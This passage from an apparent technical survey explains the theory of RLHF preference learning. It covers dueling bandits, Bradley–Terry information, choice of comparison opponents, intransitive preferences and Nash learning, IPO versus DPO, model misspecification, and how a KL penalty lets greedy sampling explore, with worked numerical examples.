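All these theorems assume that the learner sees a numerical reward. Slivkins and colleagues extend theirs to arbitrary additional feedback by replacing least squares with maximum likelihood, but the learner must still observe the reward each time. They explicitly exclude partial monitoring, where the feedback does not include the reward. Learning from comparisons generally falls into that excluded class, because the learner sees which of two answers won but neither answer's reward. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys this setting, known as the dueling bandit problem. *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game* (Gajane, 2015) proves that it belongs to the "easy" class of partial monitoring problems. A method that chooses its pairs well can therefore learn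 efficiently without seeing the reward.

The characterisation thus covers one special case of preference learning, but not preference learning as a whole. In this case, the learner always compares its chosen answer with the same reference answer and counts a win as a reward of 1 and a loss as 0. It therefore observes a reward in every round, and the expected reward is the answer's win rate, which under Bradley–Terry is highest for the best answer. The extended theorem also requires that any observation possible under one candidate be possible under every other, which holds if the fitted rewards are bounded.

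A greedy learner that drew both answers from its own policy would learn nothing, since every pair would contain its favourite twice.

### Three answers and one unlucky trial

Slivkins and colleagues do not work out this special case, but it is small enough to do by hand. The three answers have true rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the first is the reference answer, with its score fixed at 0. The learner compares each of the other two with the reference answer once. From then on, it compares its current favourite with the reference answer. It fits a separate score to each answer by maximum likelihood, keeping all scores between −3 and 3 so that none is infinite.

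The best answer beats the reference answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.881, so it loses its single trial with probability 0.119. After a loss, its score is −3, and no later comparison can raise it, because every other comparison is between the middle answer and the reference answer. The reference answer's score is always 0, so the best answer can never again be the favourite. Any other positive limit would have the same effect.

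The middle answer wins each comparison with probability 0.731 and loses with probability 0.269. Its score is log(wins/losses), within the limits, so it remains the favourite as long as it has more wins than losses. The probability that it always does follows from a standard result about random walks:

- It wins its first comparison with probability 0.731.
- Once it is one win ahead, the losses ever catch up with probability 0.269/0.731 = 0.368, so it stays ahead for ever with probability 0.632.
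- The product is 0.731 × 0.632 = 0.462.

The best answer's loss in its only trial is independent of how the middle answer fares, so with probability 0.119 × 0.462 = 0.055 the learner rejects the best answer after one comparison and gives the middle answer in every later round. This assumes that the learner returns to the reference answer if wins and losses are ever equal. If it keeps trying the middle answer after a tie, the probability rises to 0.075. In the remaining cases where the best answer lost its trial, the learner ends up with the reference answer. Expected regret therefore grows by at least 0.119 per round, since the learner never gets a reward above 1 once the best answer has lost.

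A developer would see no sign of the error in the later data. The middle answer's score converges to 1, its true value, and the policy wins 73% of its comparisons with the reference answer. Of the fitted rewards of 0, 1 and −3, only the −3 is wrong, and it belongs to the answer the learner no longer tries.

Giving each answer three initial comparisons reduces the risk, but the learner still has at least a 9% chance of permanently abandoning the best answer. The best answer loses at least two of its three comparisons with probability 0.039, which puts it below the reference answer permanently. It wins two and loses one with probability 0.277, and the learner then ignores it as long as the middle answer has won more than two thirds of its own comparisons. The middle answer wins all three of its initial comparisons with probability 0.391, and its share of wins then stays above two thirds forever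 with probability 0.494. Multiplying these last three probabilities gives 0.054, and adding the 0.039 from the first case gives 0.093.

All of these lock-ins require a learner that can stop sampling an answer completely. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that a strong enough KL penalty can make the policy explore through its own randomness.

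## Comparing every new answer with one fixed reference

A learner that draws both answers from its own policy can waste most of its rounds comparing an answer with itself. It can avoid this by drawing one of the two answers from a fixed reference policy instead. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives another reason to do this. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so a bonus for exploring uncertain answers has to measure their uncertainty relative to something. If the bonus measures it relative to the reference policy, comparisons with that policy reduce that uncertainty directly. Comparing two answers from the current policy may not reduce it at all, and a later section describes a bonus that fails for this reason.

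A fixed reference works well as long as the new answers are not far better than it. For example, if three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and we compare the second and third with the first 100 times each, the third will win more comparisons than the second more than 99% of the time. Ranking 20 candidates this way also takes only 20 sets of comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 190.

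### Two answers that nearly always win

Li and Yan construct an example in which this fails. Three answers have rewards 0, r_max − 2 and r_max, where r_max is the highest possible reward. The reference policy gives each of the two good answers with probability 1/κ and otherwise gives the one with reward 0, so κ is large when it rarely gives a good answer.

If r_max is 8, the best answer loses to the poor one about once in 2,980 comparisons, and the second-best loses about once in 404. A judge who compared the two good answers directly would prefer the better one 88% of the time. But if each is compared with the poor answer 100 times, there is a three in four chance that neither loses, in which case the learner has identical records for both.

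The slope of the Bradley–Terry curve determines how much a comparison reveals. Let d be the difference in reward between a new answer and its opponent, and let p be the new answer's chance of winning. As d increases, the log-likelihood changes at the rate 1 − p if the new answer won and −p if it lost. The average square of this rate is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The Fisher information from one comparison is p(1 − p), which is also the slope of the curve at d. After n comparisons, the estimate of d has a standard error of about 1/√(n · p(1 − p)). Because 1/(p(1 − p)) equals e^d + 2 + e^(−d), the number of comparisons needed for a given precision grows exponentially with d.

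| Difference in reward | Better answer wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 226 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 1,622 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.00034 | 11,932 |

A learner could therefore estimate the difference between the two good answers to within 0.5 by comparing them directly 38 times. If it compared each with the poor answer instead, it would need about 27,000 comparisons for the same precision, because the errors of the two estimates add up.

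A comparison can be uninformative even when each answer has a 50% chance of winning. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, consider a reward that is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The information from each comparison is then p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one answer beats the other, multiplied by a term that grows with the difference between their features. An answer paired with itself has the highest possible p(1 − p) but no difference in features, so the product is zero. They also point out that a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, where the result is nearly certain, shows little about how good either player is. They recommend pairs with varied features and moderate differences in reward.

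### How long the learner can stay stuck

In Li and Yan's Proposition 2, the learner fits rewards between 0 and r_max, adds an exploration bonus with weight α, and compares each new answer with a sample from the reference policy. The proposition assumes that β ≤ 1 and 4 ≤ κ ≤ exp(r_max/β). For any initial policy and any α > 0, with probability at least 1/64, the learner's policy has a suboptimality gap of at least 0.01 in every round after the first, up to round

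min(κ, exp(r_max)/2).

The proof considers the unlucky case in which the reference policy gives the poor answer every time, which happens with probability at least 1/16, and the learner's answers never lose to it. The best-fitting rewards are then 0 for the poor answer and r_max for both good ones. Since the reference policy gives the two good answers equally often, the new policy does too.

Li and Yan state that the second event has a probability of at least 1/4, but their calculation uses a reward difference of r_max − 1 instead of the example's r_max − 2. For r_max = 8, κ = 1,490 and a small β, the probability is about 13.5% for the first event and 12.3% for the second. The first is higher than they state and the second is lower. Their product is about 1/60, so the bound of 1/64 still holds.

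The gap is also far larger than 0.01 in this case. At β = 0.1, the learner's average reward is 7 instead of 8, and its gap is 0.93. The learner still beats the poor answer 99.86% of the time, compared with 99.97% for the best answer.

Here the learner gives the best answer in about half of all rounds, whereas in the earlier example the better answer hardly ever appeared. The learner still cannot tell that this answer is the best. Deliberate exploration does not help, however large the bonus, because the bonus only affects which answers the learner tries, and the problem comes from the opponent those answers are compared with.

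The bound depends on κ because the reference policy sometimes gives a good answer. If it gives each good answer 10% of the time, κ is 10 and the bound covers only ten rounds, because the learner's answer is soon compared with a good one. Even when κ is large, the learner usually gets evidence that the second-best answer is worse before the rounds covered by the bound end. With r_max = 8, that evidence comes with the answer's first loss, after about 800 rounds on average, whereas a few direct comparisons would show the same thing. With r_max = 16 and a correspondingly large κ, the average wait would be about 2.4 million rounds.

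Real judges also make careless mistakes, which Bradley–Terry leaves out. Suppose a judge picks at random 1% of the time. The best answer then loses to the poor one in 0.53% of comparisons and the second-best in 0.74%, mostly because of the random picks. Telling the best and second-best answers apart takes more than four times as many comparisons as with a perfectly attentive judge.

### Comparing successive policies

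Li and Yan's remedy is to let the opponent improve along with the learner. Each round of their algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw one answer from the current policy and one from the policy of the previous round, and ask the judge which is better.
2. Fit the rewards to all comparisons so far, with a bonus for rewards under which some policy would be much better than the current one.
3. Switch to the policy that is optimal for the fitted rewards, with the usual KL penalty for moving away from the original reference policy.

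Only the opponent changes from round to round, and the penalty always uses the same reference policy. In the example, if two successive policies each give the two good answers equally often, half of the pairs compare one good answer with the other, and the better one wins 88% of those comparisons.

In the proof, the regret in each round depends on the error in the estimated reward difference between an answer from the new policy and one from the previous policy, and on a term that shrinks as the bonus weight grows. This choice of opponent helps because the judge compares exactly such a pair, and the comparisons correct the errors that cause regret.

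The resulting regret bound after T rounds is

(τ + κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))) · a polynomial in the number of answers, r_max and log T.

κ and τ describe how well the reference policy agrees with the judges. Whenever judges prefer one answer to another by odds of at least τ to 1, the reference policy must give the preferred answer at least 1/κ times as often as the other. With κ = 1,490 and β = 0.1, the factor κ^β is about 2, and regret grows roughly as T^0.52. With β = 1, the factor is 1,490 and regret grows as T^(2/3), so halving the average regret per round takes eight times as many rounds.

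Earlier algorithms had regret that grew only as √T, but their bounds contained factors exponential in r_max/β. For r_max = 8 and β = 0.1, exp(r_max/β) is about 5 × 10³⁴, so regret that grows slightly faster than √T is a minor drawback by comparison. Li and Yan conjecture that any method that removes the exponential factor must have this faster growth.

The paper proves all this for a single prompt and a reward model that keeps a separate score for each answer, and it reports no experiments. The polynomial includes the square of the number of answers, so the guarantee is useless for a language model, which has an enormous number of possible replies.

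### Raising the opponent in stages

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factors in earlier guarantees to the same flat part of the Bradley–Terry curve. The proofs of those guarantees first bound the error in the predicted win probabilities, then divide by the curve's slope to get the error in the rewards. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the win probability corresponds to a reward error of 0.0004 when two answers are equally good, and about 0.3 when their rewards differ by 8.

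Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works in stages and starts with the reference policy as the opponent. Throughout a stage, the learner compares answers from its current policy with answers from the same opponent. After each comparison it refits the policy by maximising the DPO log-likelihood plus

α · (predicted probability that the policy's answer beats the opponent's).

At the end of the stage, an even mixture of all the policies from that stage becomes the next opponent. The bonus therefore increases with the predicted win rate instead of the predicted reward, and it never exceeds α, however large the rewards are.

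Two facts make the stages work. Even a poor opponent is good enough for finding a policy that clearly beats it. And once the opponent is good, win rates translate reliably into rewards. For the latter, Chen and colleagues prove that if an answer y is at most 1 better than the opponent's answer y′, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · (P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)),

where y* is the best answer and R_max is the width of the reward range.

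As a simplified example, suppose the best answer has reward 8, the first opponent has reward 0, and each stage finds an answer whose win rate against the opponent is ten percentage points below the best possible. The first stage could end with a win rate of 90% but a reward of only 2.2. If the opponent stays fixed, the learner might not improve further. If each stage's answer becomes the next opponent, the next three stages reach rewards of at least 4.4, 6.3 and 7.4.

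Their main theorem shows that about R_max stages are enough to come within ε of the highest true reward, measured without a KL penalty. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples is proportional to d · R_max⁷/ε², where d is the number of features that determine the preferences. The theorem assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that the win probabilities are linear in those features, and that β is very small.

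R_max⁷ exceeds exp(R_max) until R_max reaches about 21. With a reward difference that large, the worse answer would win about once in a billion comparisons. Depending on the constants, the theorem may guarantee no improvement at reward ranges a human judge could detect. The reasons for changing the opponent apply at much smaller ranges.

Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version of SE-POPO on Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, with another model as the judge. They dropped the part of the bonus that requires fresh samples during each update because it was too slow. After three rounds of training, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on new prompts similar to the training prompts, compared with 72.4% for ordinary online DPO and 73.0% for the exploration method of Xie and colleagues. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public test with a different judge and an adjustment for length, SE-POPO scored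 40.1%, online DPO 36.1% and Xie and colleagues' method 38.2%. SE-POPO led each time, but most of its margins over Xie and colleagues' method were small, and its replies were slightly longer than those of both other methods.

Chen and colleagues tested the choice of opponent separately by running ordinary online DPO twice, once with both answers from the current policy and once with the reference policy supplying the second answer. After the second round, the two versions beat the reference policy almost equally often, 87.0% and 86.8% of the time, but their average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09. After the third round, the win rates were 91.2% and 89.4%, and the average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63. (The published table seems to swap these last two rewards, since the main results list −0.02 for the first version.) A developer who looked only at win rates would have missed most of the difference.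 The experiment covers one model, and the same judge supplied the training comparisons and measured the rewards.

A better opponent also makes the judge's task harder. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the answers are about equally good from pairs where the judge overlooks a real difference. Both produce results near 50%, which a Bradley–Terry model fits with a small difference in reward. Neither remedy can recover a difference that the judge doesn't notice.

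### What a win rate near 100% says about a model

The same arithmetic applies when developers test a finished model against an old one. On 750 prompts, the stuck learner in Li and Yan's example would lose to the poor answer about once, and the best policy would probably not lose at all. Both win rates would be near 100%, even though the best policy would beat the stuck learner 69% of the time in a direct comparison.

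Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of a fixed opponent affects a ranking of language models. They had five models judge every pairing of 22 other models on the 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark, about 866,000 comparisons in all. They then checked how well comparisons with a single opponent reproduced the ranking from all pairings. Opponents of middling strength did best, and the strongest and weakest did worst. With one of the judges, using a mid-ranked opponent put about 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order, while using OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, misordered about 21.

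A reference that nearly always wins also separates the other models poorly, because the Bradley–Terry curve is as flat for near-certain losses as for near-certain wins. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts could not help rank the others. On average, two models got different verdicts against o3 on only 45% of prompts, compared with 61% against the opponent that best separated them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that, with o3 as the opponent, detecting a modest advantage, where one model does better on 55% of the prompts that separate the two, would take 1,372 prompts, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has.

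They advise comparing models directly when there are only two or three. For longer rankings, they recommend using a reference model of medium strength and replacing it as the models improve. An old baseline is still the right reference if the only question is whether a new method beats it.

A benchmark of professional work shows how quickly a fixed reference can become outdated. According to the research group Epoch AI, an expert compares a model's document or spreadsheet with one that a human professional made for the same task, without knowing which is which. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of these comparisons, and that four other models scored between 80.3% and 83.0%. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes this benchmark as the closest to saturation of the three it compares. The close scores alone don't prove saturation,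 because the Bradley–Terry curve still has half its maximum slope at 85%, and the models may have been about equally good. But an average can also hide many tasks that every model wins.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, argues that win rate has no upper limit as a measure because stronger models can replace the human baseline. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* rates models on the same tasks with Elo scores from blind pairwise comparisons. On an earlier version of this test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A lead of that size means Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons with Astra. If Sol beat an old opponent 99% of the time, Astra would still beat that opponent 98.7% of the time.

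## Preferences that no single reward can explain

The guarantees so far assume that one reward explains all of the judges' choices. Suppose instead that judges compare three answers with these results:

- *a* beats *c* 90% of the time.
- *b* beats *c* 60% of the time.
- *b* beats *a* 70% of the time.

If *c* is the reference answer, *a* has the highest win rate against it, but *b* is the only answer that beats both of the others.

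No Bradley–Terry reward fits these numbers. The first two results give *a* a reward 2.20 higher than *c*'s and *b* a reward 0.41 higher than *c*'s, so *b* should beat *a* only 14% of the time. Replacing the Bradley–Terry curve with another would not help, because if *b* usually beats *a*, then *b* has the higher reward and should beat *c* more often than *a* does. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives the general condition, strong stochastic transitivity. If *b* usually beats *a* and *a* usually beats *c*, then *b* must beat *c* at a rate no lower than the larger of those two, which here is 90%. The example breaks this condition without containing a cycle, since the judges' majority choices still rank *b* above *a* and *a* above *c*.

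### The ranking depends on which pairs were compared

Maximum likelihood returns a reward even when no reward fits the preferences. The table shows the result with unlimited data, when *c* has a reward of 0 and the learner compares *a* with *c* as often as *b* with *c*.

| Share of comparisons between *a* and *b* | Reward of *a* | Reward of *b* | Predicted chance that *b* beats *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
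| 80% | 0.77 | 1.49 | 67% |
| 33% | 1.03 | 1.17 | 54% |
| 10% | 1.50 | 0.77 | 33% |
| 0% | 2.20 | 0.41 | 14% |

The learner ranks *b* first when the data contain equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, but ranks *a* first once comparisons between *a* and *b* make up less than 27% of the total. More data in the same proportions would not change the ranking, only reduce the learner's uncertainty about it.

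*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) shows that when both answers in each pair come from the same policy, the best-fitting reward predicts every answer's true win rate against that policy. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the reward ranks answers by how often they beat the policy that produced the data. DPO has the same problem. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and reward-based training have the same optimum even when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as a finite best-fitting reward exists.

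Fresh comparisons can correct the error in this example. Suppose the policy starts by giving *c* almost every time, and the learner refits the reward only to pairs from its current policy. The first fit gives *a* the highest reward, so the policy moves to *a*. Most of the informative pairs now include *a*, and the next fit gives *b* a reward 0.85 higher than *a*'s. After the policy moves to *b*, the fit still ranks *b* first. This works only if the policy still produces *b* occasionally. If one answer in every pair were always *c*, the learner would never compare *a* with *b* and would stay with *a*.

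Deliberate exploration could miss the error too. After comparing *a* and *b* with *c* 1,000 times each, a Bradley–Terry learner estimates that *a*'s reward exceeds *b*'s by 1.79, with a standard error of 0.12. Under the model, comparing *a* and *b* directly would add little information, so an exploration rule based on the model's uncertainty may never select that comparison, even though it is the only one that would show the model is wrong.

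### A policy that no other policy beats

Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts which one wins. Given enough data on each pair, its predictions are right no matter how the comparisons are divided among the pairs. Even if only 100 of 1,000 comparisons are between *a* and *b*, *b* wins about 70 of them, which is enough to show that it is better.

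Without a reward, "best policy" needs a new definition. Munos and colleagues choose the policy with the highest win rate against its toughest opponent:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

No policy can guarantee a win rate above 50% against every policy, because it ties with itself. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that some policy, possibly a randomized one, guarantees 50%. This policy, called a von Neumann winner, is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which two players each pick a policy and try to win the comparison.

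In the example, the equilibrium policy always gives *b*.

| Policy | Win rate against *c* | Win rate against its toughest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always *a* | 90% | 30% |
| Always *b* | 60% | 50% |

A developer who tested only against *c* would reject the equilibrium policy.

Sometimes no single answer is an equilibrium. Munos and colleagues give an example with three raters, each of whom has a consistent ranking. From best to worst, one ranks the answers *x*, *y*, *z*, another *y*, *z*, *x*, and the third *z*, *x*, *y*. Two of the three prefer *x* to *y*, two prefer *y* to *z*, and two prefer *z* to *x*. The equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. A reward learner that kept refitting to fresh comparisons, with only a weak penalty for changing its policy, could go from *x* to *z* to *y* and back to *x* indefinitely. Exploration would make the estimates of these preferences more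 precise, but the cycle would remain.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects diverse preferences better than a reward does. In a related example with three types of rater in almost equal numbers, a tiny change in their shares switches the reward-based policy from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the equilibrium barely changes. But mixing answers does not necessarily please more people. In the cycle above, whichever answer appears, one rater ranks it first, one second and one last.

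Computing an equilibrium takes more than repeatedly beating the latest policy. A classical method, fictitious play, finds the best policy against the mixture of all past policies, and that mixture converges to the equilibrium. Storing every past version of a language model would be expensive, so the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD, uses one opponent that is part current policy and part reference policy. Each update raises an answer's probability according to its win rate against that opponent. With a KL penalty of strength τ on both players, the equilibrium is unique, and its divergence from the learner's policy after T updates is at most

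8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

At τ = 0.1, the bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 updates. This theorem assumes that the preference model is already correct and that the policy can represent any distribution over answers.

Learning the preference model from a fixed dataset is harder. The offline guarantee in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) requires data that cover the equilibrium policy against every possible rival. To confirm that *b* is the equilibrium in the example, a learner needs comparisons of *b* with *a* and with *c*, but not of *a* with *c*. Such coverage is unlikely for language models. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model that wrote the answers and the 2-billion-parameter version they wanted to train. Their online method therefore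 trains a second policy to find informative opponents for the first. Wu and colleagues prove that a greedy learner can also succeed under general preferences, and the next section explains why.

### The case against rewards

Azar and colleagues object to using rewards even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. Maximising a Bradley–Terry reward means maximising the average log-odds of winning, log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability of a win. Raising q from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Both improvements can therefore offset the same KL penalty, even though the second is barely noticeable.

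They also object that when an answer wins every comparison, as in the earlier two-answer example, its reward advantage is infinite, so no finite penalty can offset it. This is less of a problem for a separate reward model than for DPO, because developers usually regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to direct preference optimization (DPO), maximises the win probability itself, minus a KL penalty. Suppose one of two answers always wins and the reference policy gives each answer half the time. IPO gives the winner 62% of the time at a penalty strength of 1, and 99.3% at 0.1. DPO gives it 100% of the time at any penalty strength.

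IPO's target is still the win rate against a fixed policy. If that policy almost always gives *c*, IPO with a weak penalty chooses *a*, as the reward learner did. A method that aims for the equilibrium has to change the opponent as well, and an online version of IPO does this by having the current policy play against itself. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that this version converges, but also finds a possible instability, which it addresses with a modified algorithm.

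One of Azar and colleagues' illustrations is less persuasive. It has four answers, and the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. They report that DPO picks the first answer and IPO the fourth, and attribute this to the 99% win rate. But if every pair were compared equally often, an exact DPO fit would also rank the fourth answer highest, because it wins 75% of its comparisons and the first wins only about half. DPO would prefer the first answer only if the data were unrepresentative or very uneven, for instance if most comparisons were between the first and second answers.

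### When a reward is good enough

Training against a preference model takes more computation than training against a reward model, because it requires comparing answers in pairs instead of scoring each one once, and it means solving a game. The extra computation is worthwhile only if rewards fail to capture something important about the preferences.

Ye and colleagues trained a reward model and a preference model from the same starting point on the same data. With Llama-3-8B, the two differed widely only on reasoning, where the reward model identified the better answer in 87.8% of pairs and the preference model in 94.8%. Their respective accuracies were 99.4% and 98.9% on ordinary chat, 65.0% and 65.2% on difficult chat, and 87.7% and 89.5% on safety. Each test pair has a designated better answer, so these results do not show that the preferences were intransitive. The preference model may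 have done better on reasoning because having both answers as input makes errors in mathematics or code easier to detect.

In the summarisation experiment of Munos and colleagues, PaLM 2, a large Google model, judged policies trained in different ways. The policy from conventional reward-based training beat the starting policy 99% of the time. The best version of Nash-MD beat the reward-based policy 60% of the time, but several other versions tied with it or lost. A policy trained only to beat the starting policy won 15% of its comparisons with the reward-based one. It also beat the starting policy less often than the reward-based one did, 94% of the time, so choosing an answer like *a* can't explain its weakness. Munos and colleagues caution that the methods used different learned models and that they did not tune the settings for each method.

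Real preferences depart from Bradley–Terry. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested language models' choices, including between moral dilemmas. It found statistically significant violations of strong stochastic transitivity for every combination of model and dataset, after controlling for other explanations. Statistically significant violations may still be too small to change which policy is best.

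Two other common figures are weaker evidence. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found that three AI judges of long answers contradicted themselves in cycles, at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. But a judge who followed Bradley–Terry exactly, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for three answers, would produce a cycle 13% of the time by chance if asked about each pair once. Ye and colleagues mention that reward models typically predict only about 70% of human choices. Under Bradley–Terry, when two answers differ in reward by 1, even a perfect model would predict the choice only 73% of the time.

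### Models too small for the truth

A true reward may exist that the model cannot represent. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, distinguish this problem from preferences that no reward explains. In both cases, part of the expected suboptimality gap remains even with the model's best fit, and the rest comes from estimation error. More comparisons from the same policy reduce only the estimation error.

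*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward-based training and DPO fail in different circumstances when the model is limited in the scores it can give. Its example has two good answers with equal rewards and a poor one with reward 0. The reference policy gives each answer a third of the time. The limited model can only score the poor answer exactly halfway between the two good ones. For a policy, an answer's score is the logarithm of the factor by which the policy has changed that answer's probability from the reference policy's.

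Suppose the good answers have reward 1, β is 0.1, and only the policy has this limitation. Reward-based training learns the correct rewards, then finds the best policy within the limitation. That policy gives one good answer almost every time, and its regularised value is about 0.89. DPO has to fit the comparisons with the limited policy itself. The two good answers push the policy's scores equally in opposite directions, so the policy stays at the reference, with a value of 0.67.

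If only the reward model has the limitation, the results reverse. The best-fitting reward is then the same for all three answers, so reward-based training returns the reference policy. DPO can represent the optimum and reaches a value of 0.96.

Shi and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter language model, with another model supplying the true reward. Reward-based training did better than DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and used the true reward. DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the final layers of the reward model.

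One argument is that the reward is usually easier to represent in practice. A reward model only has to score finished answers. A policy writes one token, or piece of text, at a time, so it must also learn how promising each unfinished answer is. That depends on how the reference policy would continue it. Simple rewards can also need less data. If only k of d features matter, the squared error in the fitted reward after n comparisons can shrink in proportion to (k log d)/n, compared with d/n for DPO in a constructed task. With 50 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model's rate is about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants.

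Sampling from the current policy can sometimes compensate for a limited model. In the three-answer example, suppose the DPO policy slightly favours one good answer. Its samples then include more comparisons between that answer and the poor one, which push the policy further towards the good answer. Eventually it gives that answer almost every time and nearly matches reward-based training. But Shi and colleagues also show numerically that online DPO can still perform worse than reward-based training when only the policy is limited, even with a specially designed sampling rule. When the policy and reward model have the same limitations, they give an example in which online DPO beats both offline DPO and reward-based training. Where better sampling helps, it lets a limited model fit the answers that matter, but it doesn't remove the model's limitations.

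### Raters who disagree

The cycle of *x*, *y* and *z* came from pooling raters whose individual rankings were consistent. Zeng and colleagues point out that a developer could make Bradley–Terry valid in such a case by using only one rater's choices, but this would waste the other raters' data. A preference model can use every rater's choices, although it learns only what a randomly chosen rater would prefer.

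Disagreement can also be invisible in pairwise data. Suppose half of the raters in one population rank three answers *x*, *y*, *z* and the other half rank them *z*, *y*, *x*, while in a second population all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so Bradley–Terry fits both perfectly with three equal rewards. Yet *y* is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of the raters in the second.

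If each comparison comes from a different anonymous rater, a developer cannot tell these groups apart, whichever pairs are compared, and exploring more answers would not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that identifying how preferences vary among raters requires rankings of at least three answers. A developer could ask for such rankings, or record which rater made each choice and show the same person several pairs.

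## Why staying close to the reference can make exploration unnecessary

The greedy learner that locked in on an inferior answer had no KL penalty, so it could stop giving the best answer. A penalty keeps the policy random, and it can still give any answer that the reference policy can. Wu and colleagues proved that this randomness can replace deliberate exploration. At any fixed β, a learner that acts only on its current estimates approaches the regularised optimum, and its total regret grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of rounds. But the guarantee weakens very quickly as β shrinks, so it doesn't contradict the failure of passive sampling.

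### A limit on how far the policy can move

The algorithm starts from the reference policy and repeats three steps:

1. Draw one answer from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and ask the judge which is better.
2. Fit the rewards to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
3. Switch to the policy that is optimal for the fitted rewards, including the KL penalty.

The method has no exploration bonus and does not adjust for uncertainty. The theorem assumes that the true reward function is one of a finite set of candidates, all with values between 0 and 1.

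This range limits every policy the learner could adopt. For a candidate reward f, the optimal policy π_f multiplies each reference probability by exp(f(a)/β)/Z, as before. Because f(a) is between 0 and 1, the exponential is between 1 and exp(1/β). Z is the average of that exponential over the reference policy's answers, so it lies between the same limits. It follows that

exp(−1/β) ≤ π_f(a)/π_ref(a) ≤ exp(1/β).

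At β = 1, no answer can become more than 2.7 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, or less than 37% as likely. If the reference policy hardly ever gives an answer, the upper limit ensures that the optimal policy hardly ever gives it either, so the learner loses little by not knowing that answer's reward. A mistaken estimate also can't make the learner stop giving a good answer, because of the lower limit, so the learner keeps getting comparisons that can correct the mistake.

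### Why regret grows so slowly

The penalty also makes small errors in the rewards less harmful. The gap is β times the policy's KL divergence from the optimum. Near the optimum, this divergence grows with the square of the error in the rewards. Suppose β = 1 and the optimum gives two answers equally often. Misjudging the difference in their rewards by 0.1 produces a gap of 0.00125, and misjudging it by 0.01 produces a gap a hundred times smaller. Without a penalty, misjudging the difference by 0.1 could make the learner always give an answer that is almost 0.1 worse.

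In general, the gap is at most 1/β times the mean squared error in the fitted rewards, averaged over the answers of a policy somewhere between the fitted one and the true optimum. That policy obeys the same limits, so it gives each answer at most exp(2/β) times as often as the policy that collects the data. Wu and colleagues measure the errors relative to the reference policy's answers, and the judge compares answers with those same reference answers. After t comparisons the mean squared error is roughly proportional to 1/t, so its sum over T comparisons grows roughly as log T.

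For Bradley–Terry preferences, their proof gives a regret of at most

(4/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · d · log(NT/δ)

after T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ. N is the number of candidate rewards. The eluder dimension d measures how much new pairs can still reveal after all the earlier ones. The main text gives the exponential factor as exp(1/β), but the proof in the appendix gives exp(2/β)/β.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* removes the eluder dimension from the bound but keeps the factor exp(2/β)/β. Its proof uses the fact that all the policies stay within a fixed factor of one another, so the learner's old data already cover whatever it does next.

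Restricting rewards to between 0 and 1 also avoids the problem with fixed opponents described earlier. The worse of two answers wins at least 27% of the time, so comparisons with the reference policy remain informative.

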